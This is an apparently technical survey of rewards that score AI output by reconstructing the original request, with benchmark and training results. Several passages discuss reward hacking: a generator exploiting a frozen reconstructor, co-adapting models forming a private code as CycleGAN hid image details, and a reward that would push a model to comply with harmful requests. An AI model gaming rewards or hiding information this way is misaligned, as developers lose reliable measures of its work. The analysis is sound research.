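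False figures are harder to detect, because an error like the inflated cloud bill doesn't change the reconstructor's guess. Other errors do change it, as in an example from Wang and colleagues. A model asked which animal symbolises the United States answers "pandas", and the reconstructor may infer that the question was about China.

Another example contains errors of both kinds. The instruction is to list 20 animated films from the 1990s. A poor answer includes *Monsters, Inc.* (2001) and *Treasure Planet* (2002), and the reconstructor infers a request for animated films released between 1991 and 2005. The score is 0.186, against 0.381 for a good answer. The poor answer also includes the live-action films *Matilda* and *Flubber*, but these did not change the reconstructor's guess as the wrong dates did, presumably because most of the list was animated.

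Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) tested reconstruction as a way to detect false answers in *InterrogateLLM*. They asked models for the cast of a film, the author and publication year of a book, or the capital of a country. Models then reconstructed the question from each answer five times, and the method flagged the answer as false if the reconstructions differed too much, on average, from the real question. On film casts from two Llama 2 models, the detector's balanced accuracy was between 71% and 81%, depending on which models did the reconstructing. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on true and false answers, so guessing gets 50%. This is evidence that false answers often distort the brief, but many of these answers were badly wrong. The smaller Llama model got 87% of the casts wrong, meaning that they overlapped with the real cast by less than 80%.

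Slightly false answers were harder to detect. When a model listed a film's entire cast correctly but added one actor who wasn't in it, the reconstruction still named the right film, so the error went unnoticed. A board deck with one false figure is much more like this case than like an invented cast. Yehuda and colleagues also saw cases in which a model invented an answer and then recovered the question from it. Using several different models as reconstructors reduced this problem.

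Yin and colleagues offer a proof that their score penalises hallucinated reasoning. It compares a correct and a hallucinated response to which the ordinary model assigns about the same probability, and it assumes that the hallucinated one makes the prompt harder to recover. Because the score rises with recoverability, the correct response must then score higher. It is unclear how often the assumption is true. In their case study, a problem about a download that has to restart, the wrong solution ignores the restart, so the backward model assigns the original problem a lower probability. Reconstruction is well suited to catching a missing premise like this, but an arithmetic slip in the last line would leave every premise in place, so it might not make the problem harder to recover.

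### Good work that hides its brief

Good work doesn't always express its brief, either. Suppose the generator looks into the company's cloud costs and finds that most of the money goes on three products that hardly anyone uses. It writes an elegant deck arguing that the board should close them. The reconstructor returns "which products to discontinue, for the board", and the deck loses most of the 60% of the score that depends on the topic's words. Some directors would think the deck excellent, while others would complain that it didn't answer the question. The reconstructor can't distinguish an insight from a digression, because both appear only as a different topic. A judge given the brief might at least see the connection.

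Obeying a prohibition also leaves little trace, as with the ban on mentioning redundancies. The instruction about animated films prohibits descriptions, and the good answer contains none. The reconstructor inferred a request for "20 popular animated films from the 1990s" from various studios, with nothing about descriptions. Counting words can even reward disobedience. If the answer had included descriptions and the reconstructor had added "with descriptions" to the same sentence, the score would have risen from 0.381 to 0.409, because "descriptions" appears in the original instruction. A comparison function that accounted for negation would avoid this mistake, but it still couldn't give credit for obeying a rule that the reconstructor had no way to infer.

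Positive rules are easier to recover. One prompt in the benchmark asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence. When a response did this, the reconstructor inferred that the user wanted "an emoji representation of politics". That misstates the rule, but it helped the response score higher than one with a single emoji at the end. The reconstructor inferred nothing about emojis from that lower-scoring response.

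The formula penalises generic answers to a specific brief, but it also penalises useful detail when the brief is vague. Suppose someone writes "Tell me about cloud costs". A bland overview might lead to the reconstruction "Explain cloud costs", which has an F1 of 0.50. A more useful answer might lead to "Explain how idle servers raise cloud costs for small companies", which scores 0.27. The useful answer scores lower because it made choices that the brief had left open, and each choice added words to the reconstruction that the brief didn't contain.

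### Can two briefs fit one response?

Wang and colleagues accept that several instructions could in theory produce the same response, but report "zero such instances" in their data. If so, responses and instructions match almost one-to-one, which FLIP requires because it relies on a single guess.

The paper's own film example counts against a strict reading of the claim. The good answer fits at least two different instructions, the original and the reconstructed one, which has no rule about format and no ban on descriptions. More than one instruction also fits whenever a response obeys a rule that it might have followed anyway, which helps to explain GPT-5.5's poor results on PRISM's compound prompts. The claim is much more plausible for the subject of a long response than for its constraints. A direct test would reconstruct the instruction several times from each response and count how often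 the reconstructions describe different tasks.

Yehuda and colleagues say their method is limited when an answer fits many questions. For answers from the Llama 2 models, balanced accuracy was 95% to 100% on capitals, where each answer normally belongs to one country, but 70% to 79% on books, where an author may have published two titles in the same year. The gap may partly reflect this limitation, but models also know capitals much better than publication dates, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

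Refusals are the clearest case of one response that fits many requests. "I can't help with that" is the right answer to someone asking how to make a nerve agent, and to many other harmful requests. It reveals almost nothing about which request the user made, so it gets a very low score, while a response that gave the instructions would get a high one. Training on this reward would therefore push a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

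Wang and colleagues recognise this and left the safety questions out of their benchmark tests. (They also left out a set of questions with one-word answers, which give a reconstructor too little to work with.) For harmful requests they suggest inverting the score, so that a response loses points if the reconstructor can recover the request from it. They haven't tested the idea, and it has difficulties. Something has to decide beforehand which requests are harmful, which is a large part of the problem. An irrelevant answer, such as a soup recipe, would get a perfect score on the request about nerve agents. A curt refusal would score higher than a helpful one that explained what the model wouldn't do and whom to call after an exposure, because the helpful one reveals the subject of the request.

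### What the score is evidence of

Despite these exceptions, the score is usually better at identifying bad work than at confirming good work, at least where briefs are specific and refusals are rare. Suppose that half of all decks are good, and that 90% of good decks and 60% of bad decks score above some threshold. These figures are invented, but a model can often recover the brief from bad work. A deck above the threshold then has a 60% chance of being good, only slightly better than the 50% it started with, while a deck below it has a 20% chance.

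An inverse specification reward is best at catching work on the wrong topic, because changing the subject is the surest way to change the reconstructor's guess. It also provides some evidence about scope, since the recovered brief may omit requirements or add new ones. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam say that the reward also encourages a tone and level of complexity that suit the audience. This is plausible unless the title slide names the audience.

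Wang and colleagues argue that FLIP also measures accuracy and depth indirectly, because factual errors can change the inferred question and a shallow response may lead to a simpler instruction than the real one. They still call recoverability a proxy for quality, like BLEU in translation, and defend it mainly by its results across different kinds of task. The argument about depth works when the brief asks for depth, as in "compare one-year and three-year supplier contracts in detail". But if the brief just lists supplier discounts as a theme, the reconstructor may write "supplier discounts" whether the response is one vague bullet point or a careful comparison of contracts.

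Recovering the brief is an even weaker test of taste. A garish slide deck and an elegant one with the same words point to the same brief, and so do a dull opening and a memorable one. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam instead have Claude Opus 4.6 grade each slide's appearance directly.

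## Round-trip training in translation, images, chemistry and reasoning

Someone who can't read Wolof can check a translation into Wolof by having a second translator translate it back into English. If the sentence comes back intact, the translation probably kept its meaning. This check relies on *round-trip consistency*, or cycle consistency, the principle that converting an input into an output and back should return the input. An inverse specification reward applies this principle to briefs and artefacts. Researchers have applied it for longer to sentences and pictures, and more recently to molecules. In those fields they can often compare an output with a correct answer or with human ratings, so there is better evidence on whether a better reconstruction means better work.

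### Two translators that teach each other

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, turned the check into a training method. Translation systems then learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, which were expensive to collect, while text in a single language was almost unlimited. Dual learning uses the single-language text. An English-to-French model translates an English sentence $s$ into a French one, $s_{\text{mid}}$. A French-to-English model then reads the French, and the program records the probability that this model gives to the original English. The reconstruction loss is the negative log of that probability:

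$$\ell_{\text{rec}} = -\log P(s \mid s_{\text{mid}}; \theta_{\text{Fr}\to\text{En}})$$

The reward for the French sentence combines reconstruction with fluency:

$$r = \alpha\,\text{LM}(s_{\text{mid}}) + (1-\alpha)\log P(s \mid s_{\text{mid}}; \theta_{\text{Fr}\to\text{En}})$$

LM is a French language model's estimate of how natural the sentence is. The reward includes it because a recoverable sentence isn't necessarily good French. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, however, reconstruction had nearly all the weight. After each round trip, the first translation model becomes more likely to write French that earns a high reward, and the second is trained to give the original English a higher probability. The process then repeats, starting from a French sentence.

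The models need some initial training on translated sentences. In one experiment, they started with 10% of a collection of 12 million sentence pairs. Dual learning then raised the French-to-English model's BLEU score from 22.3 to 27.5, matching an ordinary model trained on the whole collection. The English-to-French score rose from 25.3 to 28.7, compared with 29.9 for an ordinary model trained on all the data.

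Reconstruction improved far more than translation did. For English sentences sent through French and back, BLEU rose from 28.3 to 48.9, a gain of about 21 points, while translation gained 3.4 and 5.2 points in the two directions. A developer who saw only the reconstruction score would have greatly overestimated the progress in translation. The two measures can also rank systems differently. A rival method that added synthetic sentence pairs to the full collection translated slightly better than the ordinary model in both directions but was slightly worse at recovering English sentences (38.2 against 39.9).

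Round-trip training still improved translations, even when reconstruction was far from perfect. *Dual Learning* (2020), a theoretical study, reports these improvements and proves that, under certain assumptions, the method beats both of the translators it starts with. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes a system that combines two forms of dual learning.

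A recent version looks much more like FLIP. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) trained NLLB models, which cover about 200 languages, on 6,000 English sentences and no text in the target language. The same model translates each sentence and then translates the result back. GRPO training rewards round trips that end close to the original, as measured by chrF++, which counts shared words and runs of characters. Compared with reference translations, the new translations scored higher in all six languages tested, by 0.9 to 4.5 points for the smaller of two models. An older method that builds synthetic sentence pairs did about equally well on average, but it needs text in the target language. The comparison function mattered here too, since rewarding chrF++ alone gave an average gain of 2.5 points and rewarding BLEU alone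 gave 1.6.

This reward has no fluency term, so the model could have drifted into producing gibberish that only it could translate back. Attia and Fikri checked for this with separate language models, which rated the new translations more natural in five languages and very slightly less natural in Bhojpuri.

### Pictures and captions

Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, used reconstruction to replace human judgements of how well a text matches a picture. They had 11 models caption each photograph, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, drew a new picture from each caption. They preferred the caption whose picture looked more like the original. They also ran the loop starting from text. Four image generators drew 12 pictures for each prompt, the model LLaVA-1.5 described each picture, and the researchers compared the description with the prompt. In this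 second loop, the prompt corresponds to the brief and the picture to the artefact. The two loops produced 866,000 comparison pairs without any human labels.

The researchers then trained a fairly small model, CycleReward, to predict the winner of each pair directly from the image and the text. It doesn't have to draw or describe anything, so it is much faster than the loop. It also agreed with human preferences more often than the raw reconstruction scores did:

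| Human preference data | Raw reconstruction score | CycleReward |
|---|---|---|
| Captions (RLHF-V) | 58.6% | 66.5% |
| Captions (POVID) | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| Generated images (HPDv2) | 60.5% | 67.7% |
| Generated images (Pick-a-Pic v2) | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Generated images (ImageRewardDB) | 54.5% | 61.3% |

Guessing would get 50%, so the raw score is a weak guide to any one pair. Some of its mistakes come from the backward model. In one case, a picture that matched its prompt lost because the description included something that wasn't in the picture. In another, a short caption beat a detailed one because the image generator made an error. CycleReward may do better because random mistakes like these partly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of pairs. FLIP and the slide reward both use the raw score, so a similar step might improve them.

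Bahng and colleagues also tried training a model to predict the exact reconstruction score instead of the winner. Its accuracy on a captioning benchmark was 41.9%, compared with 58.0% for the equivalent model trained on winners. The order of two scores seems to be more reliable than the size of the gap between them. That would be a problem for GRPO, which uses the sizes of the gaps whenever a group has more than two outputs.

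However, *CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2026) got good results by using the raw score directly as the reward in GRPO. The model writes eight captions for each of about 83,000 photographs, Stable Diffusion 3 draws a picture from each caption, and the reward is the picture's similarity to the photograph. This training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL's score on CAPability, a broad captioning benchmark, from 70.5 to 73.0. Training the same model on Bahng and colleagues' caption pairs raised it only to 70.6. The two methods used different photographs and training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the raw score, but CycleCap's gain does show that a noisy score can be good enough to train on.

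A poor comparison function can make this training harmful. CycleCap normally uses DreamSim, which measures how similar two images are in both content and look. On CapsBench, which tests whether a caption contains enough information to answer questions about the picture, training with DreamSim raised a smaller model's score from 69.7 to 72.1. Training with LPIPS, which focuses on visual structure, lowered it to 64.1. Replacing the image generator made hardly any difference.

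### Scoring by likelihood

CycleCap has to draw a whole picture to score one caption, and Wang and colleagues have to generate a whole instruction to score one response. Xia and colleagues avoided this step. Instead of asking the backward model for a reconstruction, they asked how probable it found the real input. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so a program can show it the artefact followed by the real brief, and look up the probability of each token in the brief. For a brief $x$ of $L$ tokens and an artefact $y$, the average log-probability is

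$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\phi(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the brief before token $i$.

If the brief is "cutting cloud costs" and each word is one token, the model might give the three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 after reading a good deck, for a reward of −0.61. After a deck about layoffs, it might give 0.2, 0.01 and 0.6, for a reward of −2.24. "Cutting" is equally hard to guess after either deck, because many other verbs would fit. "Costs" is fairly easy to guess even after the wrong deck, because it follows "cutting cloud". Nearly all the difference in reward comes from "cloud", the word that should matter.

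A brief reconstructed from the good deck might contain "reducing" in one sample and "cutting" in the next, which would change its F1 by a third. The likelihood involves no sampling, so the same deck always gets the same score. But computing it requires a model that reports the probability of text the developer supplies, which many commercial services don't offer. The likelihood also has no lower limit, so one very unlikely word in the brief can dominate the score.

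*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses likelihood, rather than a sampled reconstruction, to score round trips in chemistry. Chemical language models can describe a molecule in words or build one from a description, and they can predict a reaction's products or work back from the products to the ingredients. But they often fail to reverse their own work. One such model, ChemDFM, recovered the exact molecule from its own description only 17% of the time. Scoring by likelihood avoids a second full round of text generation. It also avoids the need for a measure of chemical similarity, which word-based measures such as BLEU are bad at providing for molecules written as strings of symbols.

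Kong and colleagues train one copy of the model with GRPO and keep a second copy frozen to compute the likelihoods. Outputs in a valid format get a bonus large enough that no invalid output can outscore a valid one. The bonus also stops the model from copying its input into its output, which would be like a slide that restates the brief.

After this training, which used no reference descriptions, ChemDFM rebuilt 24% of the molecules exactly. Its descriptions became much closer to human-written ones, and BLEU-2 (which counts shared words and word pairs) rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Accuracy at predicting reaction products rose from 56% to 60%, but accuracy at building molecules from descriptions barely changed (54.6% to 55.3%). The method needs a backward model that is already competent. On the round trip from products to ingredients and back, ChemDFM improved only from 3.2% to 3.3%.

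They also compared their method with RTMol, which generates a reconstruction and measures its chemical similarity to the original. With the same starting model and data, their likelihood-based method had similar or better accuracy on all but one measure and took 5 hours 37 minutes to train instead of 9 hours 14 minutes. They acknowledge that likelihood favours reliable answers over varied ones when a task has many good answers. A slide generator might likewise settle on whichever style of deck makes the brief easiest to predict.

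LEDOM, the backward-reading model from Yin and colleagues, also supplies likelihoods. They combined these with an ordinary model's likelihoods in a score called Reverse Reward, which they used to pick one of 64 attempts at each mathematics problem. With QwenMath, one of the three models they tested, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, was 73.9% for a random attempt, 78.0% for the model's single most likely answer and 80.8% for the attempt that Reverse Reward picked. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with only 30 problems, accuracy rose from 16.7% for the most likely answer to 23.3% with Reverse Reward, a gain of two problems.

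These results don't show how much the backward half contributes, because Yin and colleagues didn't report choosing among the 64 attempts by the ordinary model's probability alone. They also didn't compare Reverse Reward with a trained checker. LEDOM was strikingly weak at mathematics by itself. Before fine-tuning on mathematical text, the larger version solved under 2% of a set of school-level problems, while a left-to-right model trained on the same data solved 17%. Recovering a problem from its solution may be much easier than solving it.

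### Should the backward model learn too?

The methods differ in how they score a recovery and in whether the backward model changes during training:

| Method | What it recovers | How it scores the recovery | Backward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | a sentence | likelihood | learns alongside the forward model |
| Attia and Fikri | an English sentence | overlap with a generated sentence | same model as the forward one |
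| Bahng and colleagues | a photograph or prompt | similarity to a generated picture or text | frozen |
| Krestenitis and colleagues | a photograph | similarity to a generated picture | frozen |
| Kong and colleagues | a molecule or reaction | likelihood | frozen during each round |
| Yin and colleagues | a mathematics problem | likelihood | frozen |
| Wang and colleagues | an instruction | word overlap with a generated instruction | frozen |

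A backward model that learns can correct its own mistakes, and in translation the developer wants both models to improve anyway. But the score can also rise without any improvement in the forward model's output. In dual learning, the French-to-English model trains on the other model's French, so it may learn to decode bad French. This may explain part of the 21-point jump in reconstruction, though real improvements in both translators would also raise the score. In the extreme case, the two models develop a private code, as in CycleGAN, an image-translation system that hid details of the original picture in its output. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines.

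Xia and colleagues had some protection against this because they first trained their models on human translations, kept using those translations early in round-trip training, and scored output with a fixed French language model. A slide generator and a reconstructor trained together would need similar safeguards, such as a supply of good decks with real briefs.

Freezing the backward model forces the generator to adapt and keeps the meaning of the reward constant throughout training, which is why Kong and colleagues chose it. But the reward's weaknesses also stay constant, and the generator can learn to exploit them during training. As a compromise, they tried training the forward direction against a frozen copy, then swapping roles and using the improved model to score the other direction. On reaction data, performance kept rising in both directions over four rounds. The gains were less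 steady when the model had to generate its own training data.

### Three methods that are easy to confuse with it

*Language model inversion* also recovers a prompt from a model's output, but the person recovering it doesn't already have the prompt. Researchers often study inversion to learn how easily confidential prompts leak. Yin and colleagues cite 2023 work showing that a model's next-token probabilities reveal a lot about the preceding text. Inversion experiments measure how good the recovery method is or how exposed the prompt is, whereas an inverse specification reward keeps the recovery method fixed so that differences in the score come from the artefacts.

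*Instruction backtranslation* makes training data by generating questions for existing text. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A developer trains a model on a small set of question-and-answer pairs to predict the question from the answer. The model then generates a question for each passage in a large collection of ordinary text, and another model learns to answer those questions with the passages. The passages have no original questions to compare with the generated ones, so the process doesn't produce a reward for the passages.

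Shen and colleagues' own method is closer to an inverse specification reward, because one model answers real questions and a second learns to recover the questions from those answers. But the reconstruction loss updates only the second model, whereas an inverse specification reward updates the model that wrote the answer. An optional last step uses reconstruction to judge quality, discarding the roughly 5% of pairs that the models reconstruct worst. This filtering raised the average benchmark score from 53.2 to 54.2 on one data set and left it at about 51 on another.

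*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, also works on language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to small models they had trained to avoid toxic text. By comparing outputs from before and after that training, they inferred reward functions that predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. Different reward functions could explain the same behaviour, a standard difficulty that doesn't arise when the developer has chosen the reward.

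### What a short brief leaves unchecked

Round-trip training checks nearly everything in a translation, because nearly everything in it should also be in the source. One of Xia and colleagues' test sentences says that two cases identified in May 2013 are still the only ones confirmed in France. If the translator changed the year to 2012, the back-translation would probably repeat the error, which would lower the reward.

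A photograph shows more than its caption describes, so adding correct details can nearly always raise the caption's reward. After CycleCap training, one model's caption for a picture of a coral reef more than doubled in length. Wrong details tend to lower the reward, because the image generator will draw them.

A brief is much shorter than its artefact. The finance manager's request might be 30 words long and the deck 600, so most of the deck can't be checked against the brief, as with the inflated cloud bill. The nearest parallel is Bahng and colleagues' loop from prompt to picture and back, where the picture has lighting, colours and a composition that the prompt may not mention. They say that cycle consistency mainly measures whether information is preserved and can miss the aesthetics and style that people also care about.

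A longer brief would help. If the finance manager supplied the server bill and asked for it to appear in the deck, the reconstructor could report the figure and the program could check it, as the loop checks the year in a translation. But this works only for facts the brief's writer already has, and Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's model is supposed to do the research itself.

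## How well it ranks and trains general answers

FLIP compares two short instructions, so it checks only a small part of a long response. Wang and colleagues tested whether this check is enough to pick the best of several responses, and whether a model improves when trained with it as the reward.

### Picking the best of four

Their main test was the best-of-four benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RewardBench 2*, where a random choice is right 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues used 1,313 prompts from four subsets, which differ in what is wrong with the three bad responses:

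- **Focus** (495 prompts). A language model slightly rewrote each user's prompt, so the bad responses answer a different question from the one the user asked.
- **Factuality** (475). The bad responses contain factual errors. In some cases the benchmark's makers had told a model to slip them in.
- **Math** (183). The bad responses reach a wrong answer.
- **Precise IF** (160), short for "precise instruction following". Each prompt has an extra rule, such as answering without the letter "u", and the bad responses break it.

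Thirteen models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, took turns as the reward model. Each one used FLIP and three kinds of direct judging. A *pointwise* judge gives each response a mark from 1 to 10 without seeing the others. A *listwise* judge reads all four and names the best. A *pairwise* judge compares two at a time, and a program combines the results. These are the average accuracies:

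| Subset | FLIP | Pointwise | Listwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6% | 19.5% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 16.4% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Math | 27.2% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 17.5% |
| Precise IF | 23.3% | 12.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Average | 34.5% | 17.3% | 21.0% | 19.7% |

FLIP had the highest average with all 13 models, but it did well only on Focus. On the other three subsets it averaged 26.1%, about one point better than chance.

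### What the 79.6% advantage means

Wang and colleagues summarize these results as FLIP outperforming LLM-as-a-judge by 79.6%, which is the average of three relative gains. FLIP's 34.5% is 99.4% higher than the pointwise score, 64.3% higher than the listwise score and 75.1% higher than the pairwise score. FLIP leads the best kind of judge, listwise, by 13.5 percentage points.

The relative gains are so large partly because the judges' scores are so low. All three kinds of judge average below 25%, so a developer would have done better by picking at random. Much of this is due to the scoring rules, which count ties and unusable replies as errors. A judge that gives whole marks out of ten will often give its top mark to two responses, whereas F1 scores seldom tie. Malik and colleagues also found frequent ties when they tested language models as judges, and they award half a point when the right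 response ties with one other for first place. A developer could get the same effect by breaking ties at random.

In response to this concern, Wang and colleagues recalculated the accuracies using only the replies that a program could parse:

| Subset | FLIP | Pointwise | Listwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 61.3% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 35.5% |
| Factuality | 30.7% | 23.3% | 29.5% | 29.7% |
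| Math | 39.8% | 37.0% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Precise IF | 29.0% | 19.5% | 29.5% | 28.9% |
| Average | 40.2% | 26.6% | 34.3% | 32.9% |

FLIP's lead over the listwise judge shrinks from 13.5 points to 5.9, and nearly all of that lead comes from the Focus subset. On the other subsets, FLIP and the better judges score within about two points of each other.

This second comparison isn't perfectly fair either. Ties between marks probably still count against the pointwise judge. With Mistral, 97.7% of the pointwise replies were usable but only 8.5% of the choices were right, which is hard to explain without a lot of ties. But the listwise and pairwise judges produced fewer usable results than FLIP, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts they did handle were the easier ones. They also argue that many unusable replies are failures of judgement, because the model gives no verdict or replies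 that it doesn't know enough to decide.

Some of the failures may be due to the limit of 512 tokens per reply, which applied to every method. The Qwen3 models, which tend to reason at length, gave usable listwise verdicts only 43.5% of the time. As a listwise judge, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 3.2% on Math, so far below chance that most of its replies must have been unusable. When the Qwen3 models did give a usable verdict, listwise judging was about as accurate as FLIP (50.0% against 49.8%). The wording of the judges' prompts seems to matter less. With three Llama 3 models, three versions of the pointwise prompt all scored between 14% and 16%.

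### Why FLIP does best on Focus

The atomic-bomb prompt discussed earlier comes from Focus. Its bad responses discuss public opinion, international relations after the war, and the bomb's environmental effects. Each competently answers a question the user didn't ask. Fluent, off-topic responses like these can mislead a judge, but they change the instruction that FLIP reconstructs, so Focus suits FLIP especially well.

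The bad responses in the other subsets usually answer the right question badly. One Factuality prompt asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and a bad response invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. A reconstructor would probably still infer a question about the two forms of cricket. A Math prompt gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The good response calls it acute and scalene, and all three bad ones call it obtuse. Any of the four would lead a reconstructor to much the same question.

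FLIP's performance on Precise IF depends on the rule. On the emoji prompt, FLIP gave 0.370 to the response that obeyed the rule and 0.174 to the one with a single emoji. A ban on the letter "u" is harder to infer from a response, because few readers would notice that the letter was missing, let alone guess that the user had forbidden it.

FLIP also scored the good response slightly higher on a physics problem from Math, which asks how many billions of protons would have to turn into energy to release 63.1 joules. Both responses gave the right number of protons, about 420 billion, but the good one gave it in billions, as the problem asked, while the bad one wrote 4.20 × 10¹¹. The reconstructor inferred from the good response that the user wanted "multiples of 10⁹", and that phrase helped the response score 0.419, against 0.375 for the bad one. Neither response had an error in the physics,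 so the difference FLIP detected was one of format.

### Larger models and trained reward models

FLIP's accuracy depends little on the size of the reconstructor. Qwen3 averaged 36.3% with 0.6 billion parameters and 39.7% with 8 billion, while pointwise judging rose from 16.2% to 32.2% over the same range. FLIP's advantage is greatest with tiny models mainly because their pointwise judgments are so inaccurate.

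Wang and colleagues also tested six models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. FLIP still had the best overall average, at 37.2% against 33.9% for pairwise judging, but its lead came from Focus, where it scored 70.3% and the best judge scored 47.3%. Pairwise judging did better on Math (36.1% to 26.3%) and Factuality (32.9% to 27.9%). FLIP's Factuality score was the same as with the small models, and its Math score was slightly lower. A more capable model still won't detect an error that doesn't change the instruction it would infer.

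With the two Gemma 3 models in this group, judging was better overall. The 27-billion-parameter version averaged 45.6% as a listwise judge and 37.3% with FLIP. (The paper prints the Gemma and Qwen averages under each other's names. These figures follow from the scores on the four subsets.)

Wang and colleagues report results for large commercial models only on Focus. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77.7% with FLIP and 76% as a judge, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% and 73.4%. The judging scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, which treats ties more generously, so the differences are too small to mean much. FLIP with Qwen3-32B matched these commercial judges on Focus (76.3%) but scored far below commercial judges on the other subsets. For example, it scored 27.2% on Math and 29.0% on Factuality, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest judges that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, scored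 89.8% and 75.5%.

Judges aren't the only alternative. Developers can train a *reward model* on pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one, until it can give a single response a score directly. A small one called Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 0.6 billion parameters and learned from 26 million pairs, beat FLIP comfortably on all four subsets:

| Subset | FLIP, 13 small models | FLIP, Qwen3-32B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B |
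|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6% | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 29.0% | 58.0% |
| Math | 27.2% | 27.2% | 71.6% |
| Precise IF | 23.3% | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Wang and colleagues advise developers to use a trained reward model if one suits their task. They recommend FLIP when nobody has collected preference data or when the tasks keep changing.

The researchers tested only one way of combining the two kinds of score, a majority vote between FLIP and the three judges. It averaged 20.4%, far below the 34.5% for FLIP alone. The design was unpromising because three weak judges can easily outvote FLIP. The researchers suggest instead using FLIP to catch responses that stray from the request and judges to handle cases such as refusals.

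### Picking one response from sixteen

The earlier comparison with word overlap used FLIP to select from 16 responses to each prompt. This is harder than selecting responses on RewardBench 2 because all the candidates come from the same model and tend to be similar. Wang and colleagues took 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks and generated the responses with versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They then used five small OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models to select from the responses.

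That comparison included two of the benchmarks, IFEval and competition mathematics. The other two consist of open-ended requests and are measured by a reward score instead of a percentage. On AlpacaEval, a set of typical chatbot requests, the score rose from 2.96 to 3.80. On Human Interest, whose prompts range from electric cars to PhD applications, it rose from 29.99 to 31.51. Choosing between only two responses raised IFEval accuracy from 54.0% to 58.1%, nearly half of the total gain on that benchmark.

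FLIP did better than pointwise, listwise and pairwise judges on every benchmark. Pointwise judging came second. Listwise and pairwise judging sometimes got worse as the number of responses grew, even though these judges could compare the responses directly.

These results are more persuasive than the RewardBench 2 averages because they measure whether the chosen response is better, and ties and unusable replies no longer distort the measurement. However, the set-up needs a generator that is right only some of the time. If most of the 16 responses are right, even a good reward model can't improve much on a random choice. Wang and colleagues used an earlier, weaker version of Tulu 3 for IFEval because the final version was too good for the experiment. Malik and colleagues had found the same problem with strong generators.

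### Training on the reward

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a reward will work in training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with success at picking one response from 16. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO. Those that shared the generator's origins and training prompts gave about equally good results, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 50% to 69%. Three with higher scores did worse, apparently because they were built on a different model from the one being trained.

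Wang and colleagues therefore had to train a model to find out. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model that had not yet gone through its final stage of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each of 12,000 real requests to ChatGPT. Two runs used FLIP for the reward, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the reconstructors. Two more used the same Qwen3 models as pointwise judges, the only kind of judge that gives each response its own score.

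The five tests afterwards covered difficult reasoning (BBH), expert-level science (GPQA), following instructions that a program can check (IFEval and IFBench) and university mathematics (Minerva Math):

| Model | BBH | GPQA | IFEval | IFBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.5 | 44.9 | 75.4 | 18.8 | 89.1 | 62.3 |
| Judge, 1.7B | 85.5 | 42.9 | 78.0 | 19.5 | 91.8 | 63.5 |
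| FLIP, 1.7B | 85.8 | 43.1 | 81.3 | 20.5 | 92.3 | 64.6 |
| Judge, 4B | 86.1 | 44.6 | 78.2 | 19.6 | 91.8 | 64.1 |
| FLIP, 4B | 86.3 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 20.1 | 93.0 | 64.9 |
| Released Olmo 3 model | 86.7 | 43.3 | 85.6 | 19.8 | 92.0 | 65.5 |

FLIP beat the judge on all five tests with both reward models, but the average gains were small, at 1.1 points with the smaller model and 0.8 with the larger. The consistency is encouraging, but the paper doesn't estimate how much results vary between training runs, and differences of half a point could easily be chance. The largest gap, 3.3 points on IFEval with the smaller reward model, shrinks to 0.4 with the larger one. Wang and colleagues take the smaller model's strong result as a sign that FLIP is especially suited to small models, though it could also be luck.

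The judges did better in training than their benchmark scores suggest. As a pointwise judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 24.0% on RewardBench 2, slightly below chance, yet training on the scores it gave raised the average by 1.2 points. Ties are probably part of the explanation. The benchmark counts a tie as an error, but in GRPO two responses with the same score get the same advantage, which does no harm as long as the other scores in the group are informative.

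Another possibility is that almost any additional training of this kind would have helped a little. A run with random rewards would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include one. The five tests also don't measure how well the trained model writes. A program can check all their answers, but the case for reconstruction rests on work that can't be checked this way. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in using such tests, since a model can't raise its score on them just by writing more.

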